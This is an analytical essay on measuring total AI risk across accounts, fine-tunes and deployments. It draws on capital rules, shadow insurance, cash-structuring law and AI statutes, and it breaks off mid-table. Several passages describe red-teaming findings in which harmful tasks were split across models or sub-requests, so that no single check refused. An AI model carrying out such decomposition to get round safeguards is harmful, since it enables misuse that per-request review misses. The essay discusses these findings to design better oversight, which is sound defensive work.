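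Experiments with AI models have found a similar gap. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave models 300 programming tasks with a harmful aim. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of them, refused nearly all the tasks, while Llama 2 70B was usually willing but not skilled enough. Neither succeeded on more than about 3% of the tasks alone, but an attacker who used both succeeded on 43%. The gain varied widely between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded on 25% alone and only 31% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have replaced all of these, and GPT-4 graded the results, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Still, Claude 3 Opus contributed to the harm without producing anything harmful itself, so even a very strict test of its own answers would have found no problem.

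### Why AI has no equivalent of capital

The comparison with subsidiaries also fails on what a charge achieves. Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve list three properties that make capital useful: it is in the same unit as the loss, each euro offsets a euro of loss wherever that loss arises, and money can make good the loss later.

They argue that harm from AI agents has none of these properties. A single session might leak customer records and send a payment to the wrong person, and there is no agreed rate for converting one harm into the other. Safeguards are not interchangeable as euros are, because a provider with plenty of staff to review actions can't use them to make a deletion reversible. Some harm is also permanent, such as a data leak, which nobody can undo.

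Their formula for the severity of a harmful action makes the last point precise:

$$\text{severity}=\text{magnitude}\times(1-\psi),$$

where $\psi$ is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. With a 90% chance of detection and an 80% chance of remedy, $\psi$ is 72%, and a harm of 100 shrinks to 28 on average. If no remedy exists, $\psi$ is zero and the full 100 remains, even if detection is perfect.

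Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, when harm is irreversible, no budget for detection and reversal is large enough to meet a limit on the worst cases, so only prevention works. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action, so it has little force where an agent must wait for a person's approval before acting. Compensation cannot undo permanent harm, but it is still useful. Insurers routinely pay it for deaths and injuries, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful.

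Under ES, the firm with five subsidiaries would have to hold €400 million, which could pay claims. But a high risk figure for a set of AI deployments protects people only if it leads the provider to restrict the deployments in advance, for example by limiting what they can do or how many run.

### What splitting costs the person who does it

As with subsidiaries, splitting has costs that may be high enough to discourage it. Suppose that the provider charges for the points in excess of 10, and that opening each account costs as much as the charge for $c$ points. The user with 30 points pays $20+c$ with one account and $3c$ with three accounts of 10 points each. Splitting therefore saves the user money only if $c$ is less than 10, the size of the free allowance.

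The cost also rises with the amount of misuse. If an account costs €20 and the threshold is 10 points, a user who stays just below it pays about €2 a point, so 3,000 points would take about 300 accounts and €6,000. The provider can double that price by halving the threshold, but it will then review more harmless accounts. It can also make accounts harder to open, for example by checking identities, but this inconveniences honest customers too. Either step might put off someone with little to gain, but a group that expects a large profit would accept an expense of €6,000.

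None of this helps much when the harm arises only from combining the pieces of a task. The number of accounts needed then depends on the number of pieces, and four may be enough whatever the threshold is.

The person who splits a task must also coordinate the pieces and put the results back together. Jones and colleagues measured something close to the effect of this extra work. When they divided the programming tasks into steps but gave every step to the same model, the success rate of Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B fell from about 25% to about 17%. These models seldom refused, so dividing the work had little benefit. With two complementary models, the gain was much larger than the loss. Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, but their figures only partly support this. With Claude 3 Opus as the capable model, replacing the smallest Llama 2 model with the largest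 raised the success rate from 10% to 43%, but the middle-sized one reached only 4%. Replacing the weakest Claude 3 model with the strongest made little difference.

Lost context hinders the evader, but it may hinder whoever checks the pieces even more. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined a system in which one program divides a task and passes the parts to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On 43 harmful tasks, the model consistently refused the whole task but did not refuse the parts. The researchers selected these tasks because of that contrast, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with harmful tasks in general. It does show that software can already coordinate the parts, and that a check can fail because each part arrives without its purpose, which the person behind the task still knows.

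Accumulation has no such costs, because nobody is splitting anything. A business adds a deployment when it expects the deployment to pay for itself, and its accounts leave out the extra risk to everyone else.

| Rule applied to each unit | Mechanism | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| VaR for each subsidiary | Splitting by probability | A better measure, such as ES; joint measurement also works |
| Limit on a fine-tune's rate of harmful answers | Splitting by probability | A charge that rises in proportion to the rate, if the harms add up |
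| Review of accounts with more than 10 points | Splitting by size | A charge with no free allowance, if the harms add up; otherwise only joint measurement |
| Legal duties above a third of the original computing power | Splitting by size | Joint measurement of successive modifications |
| Limit on the chance of failure of each deployment | Accumulation | ES for each deployment, but only if somebody adds up the figures |
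| Legal threshold for a single incident | Accumulation | Only joint measurement of many incidents |
| Any check on pieces that are harmless alone | Harm that arises only in combination | Only joint measurement |

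## Deciding which units are counted together

When a risk shows up only in the total, somebody has to decide which units to add together. That decision comes before the choice of measure, because neither VaR nor ES can reflect the risk of a unit left out of the total. It also affects behaviour, since a firm that can't change a rule may still be able to move part of its business to where the rule doesn't apply. Insurance and banking supervisors have long dealt with both problems, while most AI rules on the subject date from 2025 or later.

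### Consolidation and joint liability

Consolidation means measuring connected units as if they were one. Solvency II essentially requires this of insurance groups. A group with a full internal model, for example, must draw up a balance sheet for the whole group. Transfers between subsidiaries then cancel out, so they no longer lower the group's capital requirement.

Weber points out that whether a firm wants its subsidiaries measured together depends on the risk measure. Under 99% ES, the five subsidiaries in the earlier example need €400 million if the regulator measures them separately and €100 million if it measures them together, so the managers gain from being measured as a group. Under VaR, the subsidiaries need nothing if measured separately and €100 million if measured together, so the managers gain by keeping them from counting as a group. He suggests the managers might do this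 by setting up a network of companies with several owners each, some of them outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where European supervisors may have no authority. He gives no example of an insurer that has done so.

Other rules besides VaR have this effect. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed a new charge for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. One component took 11% of an income-based measure of the bank's size up to €1 billion, and a rising share of anything above that, reaching 29% beyond €30 billion. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) warned in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* that such a charge could be higher for a whole bank than for its parts combined. Under the proposed formula, this component is €15.0 billion for a bank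 measured at €60 billion, but €12.7 billion in total for two banks half that size. Rates in the final standard rise less steeply with size.

Weber argues that consolidation would leave a serious problem even if regulators applied it worldwide. Suppose a group has two subsidiaries, North and South, and €100 million of capital to cover a possible €100 million loss. The consolidated balance sheet shows that the group has enough capital, but not which subsidiary holds it. If North holds the money and the loss falls on South, the owners can let South fail, because limited liability protects the rest of the group. South's policyholders lose €100 million and the group keeps €100 million. The managers can arrange this beforehand by moving assets from South to North. Weber therefore wants to combine consolidation with joint liability, which would make each company in the group responsible for the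 others' debts.

This matters under ES too, because the reduction from €400 million to €100 million is safe only if the €100 million is available to whichever subsidiary suffers the loss. Similarly, if an AI provider adds up misuse across a customer's four accounts but suspends only one, the customer can carry on with the other three.

### Shadow insurance

The working paper *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2013, revised 2016) measured how much business American life insurers had moved across a regulatory boundary. From 2000, new regulations forced these insurers to hold much larger reserves against some kinds of new policy. In 2002, South Carolina began to let them set up captives, which are reinsurers within the same group. The insurer transfers liabilities to the captive, which faces looser requirements. Other states soon passed similar laws, and a captive in Vermont needed only $250,000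 of equity.

Suppose that an insurer must hold assets worth 110% of its liabilities, while a captive needs only 102%. The insurer has too few assets, so it moves most of its business to a captive:

| $ million | Liabilities | Assets required | Assets held | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer before the transfer | 100 | 110 | 106 | −4 |
| Insurer after the transfer | 40 | 44 | 44.8 | 0.8 |
| Captive | 60 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 0 |

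Both companies now pass. Together they have the same assets and liabilities as before, and are still $4 million short of the insurer's standard.

Koijen and Yogo collected the reinsurance agreements that insurers reported for 2002 to 2012. They called a reinsurer "shadow" if it belonged to the same group as the insurer, was exempt from the usual reporting and capital rules, and had no rating from the agency A.M. Best. Liabilities transferred to shadow reinsurers grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012, overtaking the $270 billion the industry had placed with unrelated reinsurers. Only 78 of 521 companies used shadow reinsurers in 2012, but they had 48% of the market. These companies transferred 25 cents of every dollar insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

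The effect on safety is less certain, because most captives keep their accounts confidential, even from regulators in other states. Iowa published figures for eight captives, whose combined equity in 2014 was minus $2.7 billion by the standards for ordinary insurers. Koijen and Yogo assumed that captives generally had no equity by those standards, and that the transferred business was as risky as the rest. On those assumptions, the average company using shadow insurance was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as its published figures implied. They acknowledge that the original requirements may have been too strict, and they estimate that shadow insurance lowered the average user's prices by about 10%.

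The insurers moved liabilities to a place with weaker rules but remained responsible for the policies they had sold, so their method was different from Weber's. Even so, the growth from $11 billion to $364 billion is good evidence that firms will reorganise on a large scale to take advantage of a boundary that leaves out their affiliates.

### Adding up cash deposits

American banks must report any cash deposit or withdrawal of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A customer with $30,000 might try to avoid a report through splitting by size, depositing $7,500 four times. An aggregation rule and a separate criminal offence address this.

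eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* covers all of a bank's domestic branches. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Four deposits of $7,500 therefore lead to a report if they are made on the same day, but not if they are spread over four days, one each day.

The rule also needs a test for who counts as the same person. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and premises, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. One deposits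 $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, so the bank has to report the combined $11,000.

One weakness of the rule is that it applies only if the bank knows of the connection. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) considers two banks that belong to one holding company, where one takes deposits for the other. The second bank has to add up those deposits only if its staff know they belong together or its existing systems let it connect them. A similar rule for AI providers would favour those that never built a system for linking accounts. A duty to make reasonable efforts to find connections would avoid this.

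The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions below the threshold to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, the offence covers any amount of cash, at any number of banks and over any number of days. The customer who deposits $7,500 a day can therefore be guilty even though no bank had to file a report. However, the prosecution has to prove the purpose, and the manual warns examiners not to assume it when somebody deposits $9,900 on a Monday and again on the Wednesday.

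An AI provider could copy both rules. It could add up the points of all the accounts it knows the same person controls, and its terms of use could forbid spreading requests over several accounts to avoid a review. Neither measure would help with accumulation, where the deployments belong to different customers.

### Modified models and affiliates in AI law

AI laws usually draw their boundaries around companies and models, not accounts or deployments. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act does not itself settle who is responsible for a model that somebody else has modified. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for very widespread harm. The guidelines use the modification's computing power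 as a proxy for such a change, with a threshold of one third of what the original model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

That threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that anything the original provider develops from its own model, including a fine-tune, counts as the same model. A provider that makes 50 fine-tunes is therefore responsible for all of them as one model. If 50 other companies make one each, most will have no duties as model providers, and any above the threshold will be responsible only for their own modifications. Computing power is also a poor guide to danger, since training a model to stop refusing harmful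 requests can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission says that it will base its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. Two further rules can move responsibility to another company:

- If the original developer has excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*.
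- A company that changes an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, a legal category that includes many recruitment tools, may become the provider of the modified system. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that this can also affect the original provider. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment.

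California's SB 53 does more to stop a company from dividing itself. Its heavier duties apply to developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, so a company can't escape these duties by putting its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. A customer who makes a small fine-tune does not become a frontier developer, because the customer would have to use that much computing power itself.

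New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that bring it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The version the legislature passed that June also covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a process called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Under such a rule, coverage depends on which model a system was distilled from as well as on its size. This matters because a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability at a far lower training cost.

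None of these laws adds up the harm from all the deployments of one model. The EU comes closest, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from the models' use as well as their development. But the providers still largely decide how to count that use.

### Resellers and cloud platforms

Many requests reach a model through another company, and the provider may see one large account with thousands of people behind it. It can use its contract with a reseller to look further. The contract might require the reseller to:

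- attach a fixed code to each end user's requests, so that the provider can add them up without learning the user's name;
- verify the identity of users who want large volumes or fewer safeguards;
- suspend an individual user at the provider's request, and report users whom it has suspended itself;
- impose the same terms on any company to which it resells access.

The code has a limitation. If each reseller creates its own codes, a person who uses two resellers looks like two people.

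A cloud platform may run the model on its own servers and promise its customers that the developer won't see their requests. The developer then has to ask the platform to report totals. The developer also needs a right to audit those totals, since the platform earns money from the use it is supposed to limit.

### What stays outside the boundary

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a copy without an account, and the developer can't count the copies or withdraw them. It therefore has to estimate the total risk before release, by assuming how many people will use the model and how many will remove its safeguards. The EU exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

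Use is also hard to count when it is divided between competing providers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attacker combined Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Even if Anthropic had linked all the attacker's accounts, it would have seen only Claude's part of the work. To detect such a combination, providers would have to share records or send them to a common body, as banks send their reports to FinCEN.

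An auditor should report the total alongside a list of the uses it leaves out, with a rough estimate of their size. Otherwise a reader may mistake the risk from one provider's known accounts for the model's total risk.

### A checklist for drawing the boundary

The checklist starts with ownership, which a provider can often establish from billing records. The later questions are for finding connections between units with different owners.

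1. Common owner: does one person or company control the units? Look at who pays and who gives instructions, and include affiliates. Two businesses with the same shareholder may be independent, so look for the kinds of evidence that FinCEN lists, such as shared staff or mixed funds.
2. Common purpose: are units with different owners working on parts of one task? Requests that fit together, or one account's output turning up in another's request, are evidence of this, and statistical methods can help to find it.
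3. Common model: do the units run the same model or one derived from it? Keep a record that traces each fine-tune and distilled model to its original, and include the provider's internal uses.
4. Common infrastructure: do the units rely on the same safety filter, software tool or source of data? One fault could then make them all fail together.

When deciding which units to count together, ownership and purpose matter most for deliberate misuse, while models and infrastructure matter most for accidents. Shared infrastructure is weak evidence of a common purpose, since thousands of students may use one university network.

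A unit can belong to several groups. Suppose a provider has 1,000 deployments, 600 on one model and 400 on another, and 700 of them share a filter. The provider should calculate a total for each model and one for the filter, but not add the three together, because that would count 700 deployments twice. For each group, it should also name someone with the authority to restrict every unit in it. Without that authority, joint measurement has the weakness that Weber found in consolidation without joint liability.

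Sometimes it will remain unclear whether to count two units together. If the harms add up and the provider sums the ES of every unit, treating two connected units as separate can't make the total too low. The total can be too low if the provider leaves out a unit or separates units whose harm arises only in combination. An auditor with limited time should therefore check first that the list of units is complete, and then look for units that share a purpose.

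### The privacy cost of linking customers

A provider has to collect and compare details such as names, payment cards and devices to link accounts with the same owner. Linking accounts by common purpose is more intrusive because the provider has to examine what people ask. Some customers have good reasons to keep two accounts apart, such as a doctor who uses one for work and another to ask about her own illness. A record that joins the accounts does more damage in a leak than separate records would, and a mistaken link could lead a provider to suspend one person for another's conduct.

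Thresholds can also become more intrusive without anyone changing them. The $10,000 limit for cash reports dates from 1970, when $10,000 was worth more than $80,000 in today's money, so banks now report many transactions that would once have been too small to report. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted a higher limit. One bill, the U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation.

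In the EU, a provider needs a legal basis for linking customers and may collect only the personal data that the purpose requires. According to Mayer Brown, this year's amendments to the AI Act let providers process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That permission doesn't cover searching for misuse, which a provider must justify under general data-protection law.

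A provider can reduce the intrusion by comparing scrambled identifiers instead of names and deleting the links after a fixed period. It can also link only accounts that already look suspicious, but this again lets each account carry some risk that is never added to the total. If the provider looks for connections only among accounts with at least 5 points, the user whose requests earn 30 points can spread them over seven accounts, with about 4.3 points each, and the provider will never compare those accounts. Lowering the limit to 2 points would force the user to open 16 accounts, but the provider would have to examine the connections of many more people who have done nothing wrong.

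## Choosing a measure for the total

After listing the units it will count together, a provider must combine their separate risks into one figure. Four common measures are expected harm (the average over all possible outcomes), the chance of at least one failure, VaR, and ES. They can rank two situations differently, mainly because units that fail together affect each measure differently.

### One example, four measures

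Suppose a provider has 10,000 deployments, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing severely in a given year. Every failure does the same amount of harm and the harms add up, so we can measure the total harm by the number of failures. The expected harm is $10{,}000\times 0.0001=1$ failure a year, regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

If the deployments fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

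$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

The chance of five or more failures is 0.37%, and the chance of six or more is 0.06%, so the 99.9% VaR is 5. The worst 0.1% of years are the 0.06% with at least six failures and another 0.04% with five. Those years average about 5.7 failures, which is the 99.9% ES.

Now suppose instead that a single fault would bring down all 10,000 at once. There is then a 0.01% chance of 10,000 failures in a year, and otherwise there are none. The 99.9% VaR is 0, because 0.01% is below the 0.1% that the rule disregards. The ES is

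$$\frac{0.01\%\times 10{,}000+0.09\%\times 0}{0.1\%}=1{,}000.$$

At the other extreme, exactly one deployment fails every year, and each is equally likely to fail. VaR and ES are then both 1. Real deployments are unlikely to behave this way, but no arrangement with the same average has a lower ES. The table also includes a case in between, with 20 groups of 500 deployments. All the deployments in a group fail together, and each group fails independently of the others.

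| | Expected harm | Chance of at least one failure | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one fails each year | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| All independent | 1 | 63% | 5 | 5.7 |
| 20 groups of 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 500 | 501 |
| All fail together | 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 1,000 |

Expected harm is the same in all four rows. The chance of at least one failure is lowest in the last row, where a failure would be most destructive. VaR rises from 1 to 500, then drops to 0 when the provider merges its 20 groups into 10 groups of 1,000. It drops because the chance that any group fails falls just below 0.1%, even though the smallest possible disaster has doubled. Measuring the five subsidiaries jointly repaired the VaR rule for them, but joint measurement isn't enough here because these VaR figures already cover all 10,000 deployments together.

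ES puts the four arrangements in the right order, but it can miss differences in how concentrated the harm is. With 10 groups of 1,000, the 99.9% ES is 1,000, the same as when all 10,000 fail together. Once all the harm falls within the worst 0.1% of years, the 99.9% ES is just the expected harm divided by 0.1%, however concentrated that harm is. At 99.99%, ES is about 1,000 for the 10 groups and about 10,000 when all fail together. A provider should therefore report ES at more than one level, particularly as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a single language model to adapt to different ES levels, finds no universally accepted procedure for choosing the level in any field that uses the measure.

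### An upper bound from separate figures

Each deployment has a 0.01% chance of one failure, so its 99.9% expected shortfall (ES) is 0.1. Summed over 10,000 deployments, this gives 1,000, which is also the ES for the total when all the deployments fail together. Because ES is subadditive, no other dependence between failures can give a higher ES for the total.

This bound holds because the average total over its worst 0.1% of years is the sum of the deployments' averages over those same years. Each deployment's average over those years is at most its average over its own worst 0.1% of years, which is its ES. The argument holds however failures depend on one another, but it assumes that the total harm is the sum of the deployments' separate harms. The bound can therefore fail when some harm arises only from deployments in combination.

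The bound lets an auditor pass some providers without finding out which deployments might fail together. If the limit on the total ES is 2,000 failures, the provider passes on the bound alone. But if the limit is 100, the provider has to show that its failures are largely independent. For independent failures, the bound is about 175 times the true total ES.

The VaR of the total can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. Each deployment has a 99.9% VaR of 0, so the sum is also 0, but the VaR of the total could be as high as 999 if a batch of 999 deployments failed together slightly more often than once in 1,000 years. The sum of the ES figures is also an upper limit for the VaR of the total, because VaR never exceeds ES at the same level.

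### Mergers that leave more losses uncovered

Because ES is subadditive, two firms that merge may hold less capital than they did apart. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006) show in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?* that this reduction can go too far. In their example, scaled up here, two insurers each face a loss that is equally likely to be any amount up to €100 million. The two losses are identical in the worst 10% of cases and independent in the rest. The 85% ES is €92.5 million for each insurer, or €185 million in total, but €180 million for the pair combined, so a merger releases €5 million of capital. The average uncovered loss rises from about €0.56 million for the two separate insurers to €1 million after the merger.

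The problem arises when both businesses have a bad year at once, since neither then has a surplus to help the other. Dhaene and colleagues prove that no subadditive measure fully avoids it. If there is any chance that both firms' losses will exceed their capital at the same time, ensuring that a merger never increases the uncovered loss requires the merged firm to hold at least as much capital as the two held separately. VaR can fail in the same way in cases where it is subadditive.

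They propose a milder test, which weighs the uncovered loss against the cost of holding capital. If each euro of capital $d$ costs $\varepsilon$ a year, the total cost is

$$C(d)=\mathrm{E}\big[\max(L-d,\,0)\big]+\varepsilon d,$$

and a merger should not raise it. The cheapest amount to hold turns out to be the VaR at level $1-\varepsilon$, and the cost that remains is $\varepsilon$ times the ES at the same level. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, a firm would hold its 99% VaR, and its yearly cost would be 1% of its 99% ES. VaR is thus a sensible answer to the question of how much to set aside, while ES measures how bad the risk is after the firm has done so. Capital equal to the ES also passes the milder test, because every subadditive requirement at least as large as that VaR does.

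A provider of AI deployments has no capital to release, but it can make a similar mistake. If it found that its total ES was 5.7 instead of 1,000 and loosened its safeguards as a result, it would be poorly protected in a year when the failures were not independent after all. The objection does not apply to a provider that measures the total jointly and keeps its safeguards as they were.

### Where VaR is subadditive after all

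*Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) concludes that a lack of subadditivity is not by itself a reason to give up VaR. The argument depends on the tail index $\alpha$, which describes how fast large losses become improbable. The chance of a loss above $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. For two independent losses with the same index, the VaR of the pair far in the tail is about $2^{1/\alpha-1}$ times the sum of the separate VaRs. Most financial assets have an index between 3 and 5. At 3, the pair's VaR is about 63% of the sum, and it is higher than the sum only if the index is below 1.

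They allow an exception for assets that hardly move most of the time and occasionally jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate that a government may devalue. Violations for these assets are likely to be "a matter of serious concern". An AI deployment that works for years and then fails severely is much more like the fixed exchange rate than an ordinary share.

Harm also differs from investment returns in that it is never negative. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) proves that for such losses, VaR is subadditive at every level only if all the losses rise and fall together. Otherwise, the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs at some level. For the 10,000 independent deployments, this happens at 99.9%, where the total has a VaR of 5 and the separate VaRs add up to 0. At 99.995%, each deployment has a VaR of 1, so the separate VaRs add up to 10,000, far more than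 the total's VaR of 7.

If all the deployments fail together, the VaR of the total equals the sum of the separate VaRs at every level, so subadditivity holds. But the 99.9% VaR is still 0. So even if Daníelsson and colleagues were right about AI harms, VaR would remain a poor measure of the total, mainly because it ignores losses beyond the cut-off.

### Data and backtesting

Banks and regulators have had practical reasons to prefer VaR. Daníelsson and colleagues note that it needs less data and is easier to backtest, that is, to check past forecasts against what happened. A bank expects its losses to exceed a 99% daily VaR on two or three of 250 trading days, and twelve such days would show that its model was wrong. To check ES, the bank would also have to compare the average size of those losses with its forecast, and two or three losses are too few to estimate an average reliably. The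 Basel standard that replaced VaR with ES for setting capital still uses VaR for backtesting.

VaR loses this advantage for a yearly total at 99.9%. Losses should exceed VaR only about once in 1,000 years, so nobody can backtest either measure on the provider's own record. If all 10,000 deployments always fail together, there is a 99.9% chance of ten years without a single failure. A provider can test only the inputs, such as the failure rate of individual deployments and the harm each failure does.

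VaR needs less data because it leaves out the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate. ES requires an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, and for AI there is little evidence to base that estimate on. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), even a basic model of AI catastrophes has to start from the distribution of losses given that an event occurs. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds that recorded AI losses are too infrequent to show how strongly extreme losses cluster, and that the only option is to use similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates.

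Perrier suggests starting with data on an older process, such as warehouse robots without AI, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. If that probability is 0.5%, the 99% VaR rises to at most about the 99.5% quantile of the older process, however extreme the added failure is. The ES includes the failure in full, so it depends heavily on a guess about the failure's size. This is a drawback, but because the guess appears in the calculation, an auditor can question it and see how much changing it affects the total.

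### Losses with an infinite average

With a tail index of 1 or less, the average loss is generally infinite. The average of past losses never settles, because every so often a new loss outweighs all the earlier ones. ES is then infinite too, but VaR is still finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and of less than 1 for deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics. People often compare these events with AI catastrophes.

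Chen and Wang accept the objection that no loss can be larger than everything there is to lose, but they defend the models for fitting the data better in many cases. They also warn that imposing a maximum loss can give varying or misleading results. To see the problem, suppose that the loss from an incident is at least €10,000 and has a tail index of 0.7.

| Assumed maximum loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
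|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €7.2 million | €194 million |
| €10 trillion | €7.2 million | €1.65 billion |
| None | €7.2 million | Infinite |

The ES depends mostly on the assumed maximum, so an analyst who reports it should state the maximum and justify it, for example by the number of people or the value of the systems exposed. The VaR looks more stable only because it leaves out every loss above €7.2 million, and either figure is of little use without the other.

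The usual advice to spread risk can also fail when losses are this heavy-tailed. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) compares two ways of dividing the same exposure among 100 independent losses with an index of 0.8. Dividing it evenly gives a higher VaR at every level than putting 95% of it into one of them. Spreading makes it more likely that at least one part suffers an enormous loss, and one hundredth of that loss may still be very large. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves that, at any given level, spreading still raises VaR if each loss is capped, provided the cap is high enough. A provider therefore can't assume that many small independent deployments are safer than a few large ones.

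### What recent AI risk papers measure

Much of the recent work on AI risk uses averages. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and gives each component of a system a budget for its share. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want AI companies to adopt common thresholds for misuse, also based on expected harm. For each route of attack $j$, they multiply the yearly number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success:

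$$\mathrm{E}(H_j)=N_j\times P_j\times h_j.$$

One way to measure the total is to add up the expected harm from each route and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. The sum is valid regardless of how the attacks depend on one another. But an expected harm of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand thefts of $1 million each year or a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, and a threshold on expected harm treats the two the same.

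Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly chance of at least one successful incident and its expected impact. They ask experts for a range around each quantity, but the ranges express uncertainty about the average, not how widely individual outcomes vary. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total where tails are heavy, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. They give no single figure for total risk because credible estimates required very detailed scenarios, which left too many other scenarios uncovered.

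Nagaraj and Lee make the clearest case for ES. They simulated 500,000 customer sessions with an AI agent that could send money. A small share of the harmful actions were irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000. Without safeguards, the 99% VaR was about $17,000 a session and the 99% ES about $166,000. As they added safeguards step by step, the VaR fell below a limit of $2,500, but the ES levelled off above it. The safeguards had made the large transfers too rare to affect the VaR, but no smaller. If each costs $80,000, the ES can meet the limit only if they happen in fewer than about 1 in 3,200 sessions. The parameters are illustrative, so the gap between the two measures matters more than the dollar amounts.

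Other papers apply ES to the answers of one model. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and compared average harm scores over the worst 5% of prompts. Three language models, two of them among the 11 tested, scored the answers. *SHARP* reports that models with similar average scores can differ more than twofold in the tail. Its main results give little support for this, because the average and the 95% ES rank the 11 models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 5% also refers to prompts, not to years or deployments, so a good score sets no limit on the total harm from a model that millions of people use.

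### Matching the measure to the decision

Expected harm suits decisions that repeat many times, such as choosing the safeguard that prevents the most harm for its cost. The chance of at least one failure suits harm so grave that a single case is unacceptable. VaR helps with planning capacity. If failures are independent, a team that can handle five a year will be large enough in 99.9% of years. ES is the best of the four for setting a limit on the total, as long as the provider also states the level and any assumed maximum.

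The measures also differ in what an auditor can do with figures for separate units:

| Measure | If harms add up, the sum of the units' figures is |
|---|---|
| Expected harm | the exact total |
| Chance of at least one failure | an upper bound |
| VaR | neither the total nor a bound |
| ES | an upper bound |

For the 10,000 deployments, the bound on the chance of at least one failure is 100%, which is no help. It becomes useful when failures are rarer. For example, if each deployment had a one in 100 million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure could not exceed 0.01%.

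A provider can combine measures, as Nagaraj and Lee do. They set an ES limit for each kind of harm, so that nobody has to convert leaked records into dollars. They also set a separate cap of 0.1% per session on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. A million sessions at that rate would produce about 1,000 catastrophes, so they check the cap against the number of sessions. A provider with a thousand deployments would have to set one cap for all of them together and then calculate the limit for each session.

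## Estimating rare failures from tests much smaller than deployment

Every measure of total risk depends on how often a single unit fails, and providers usually estimate that rate from tests. A model may answer a few thousand test questions before release and a billion real ones afterwards. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can happen thousands of times after release.

### What a clean test rules out

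Suppose that each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that a million uses could include |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
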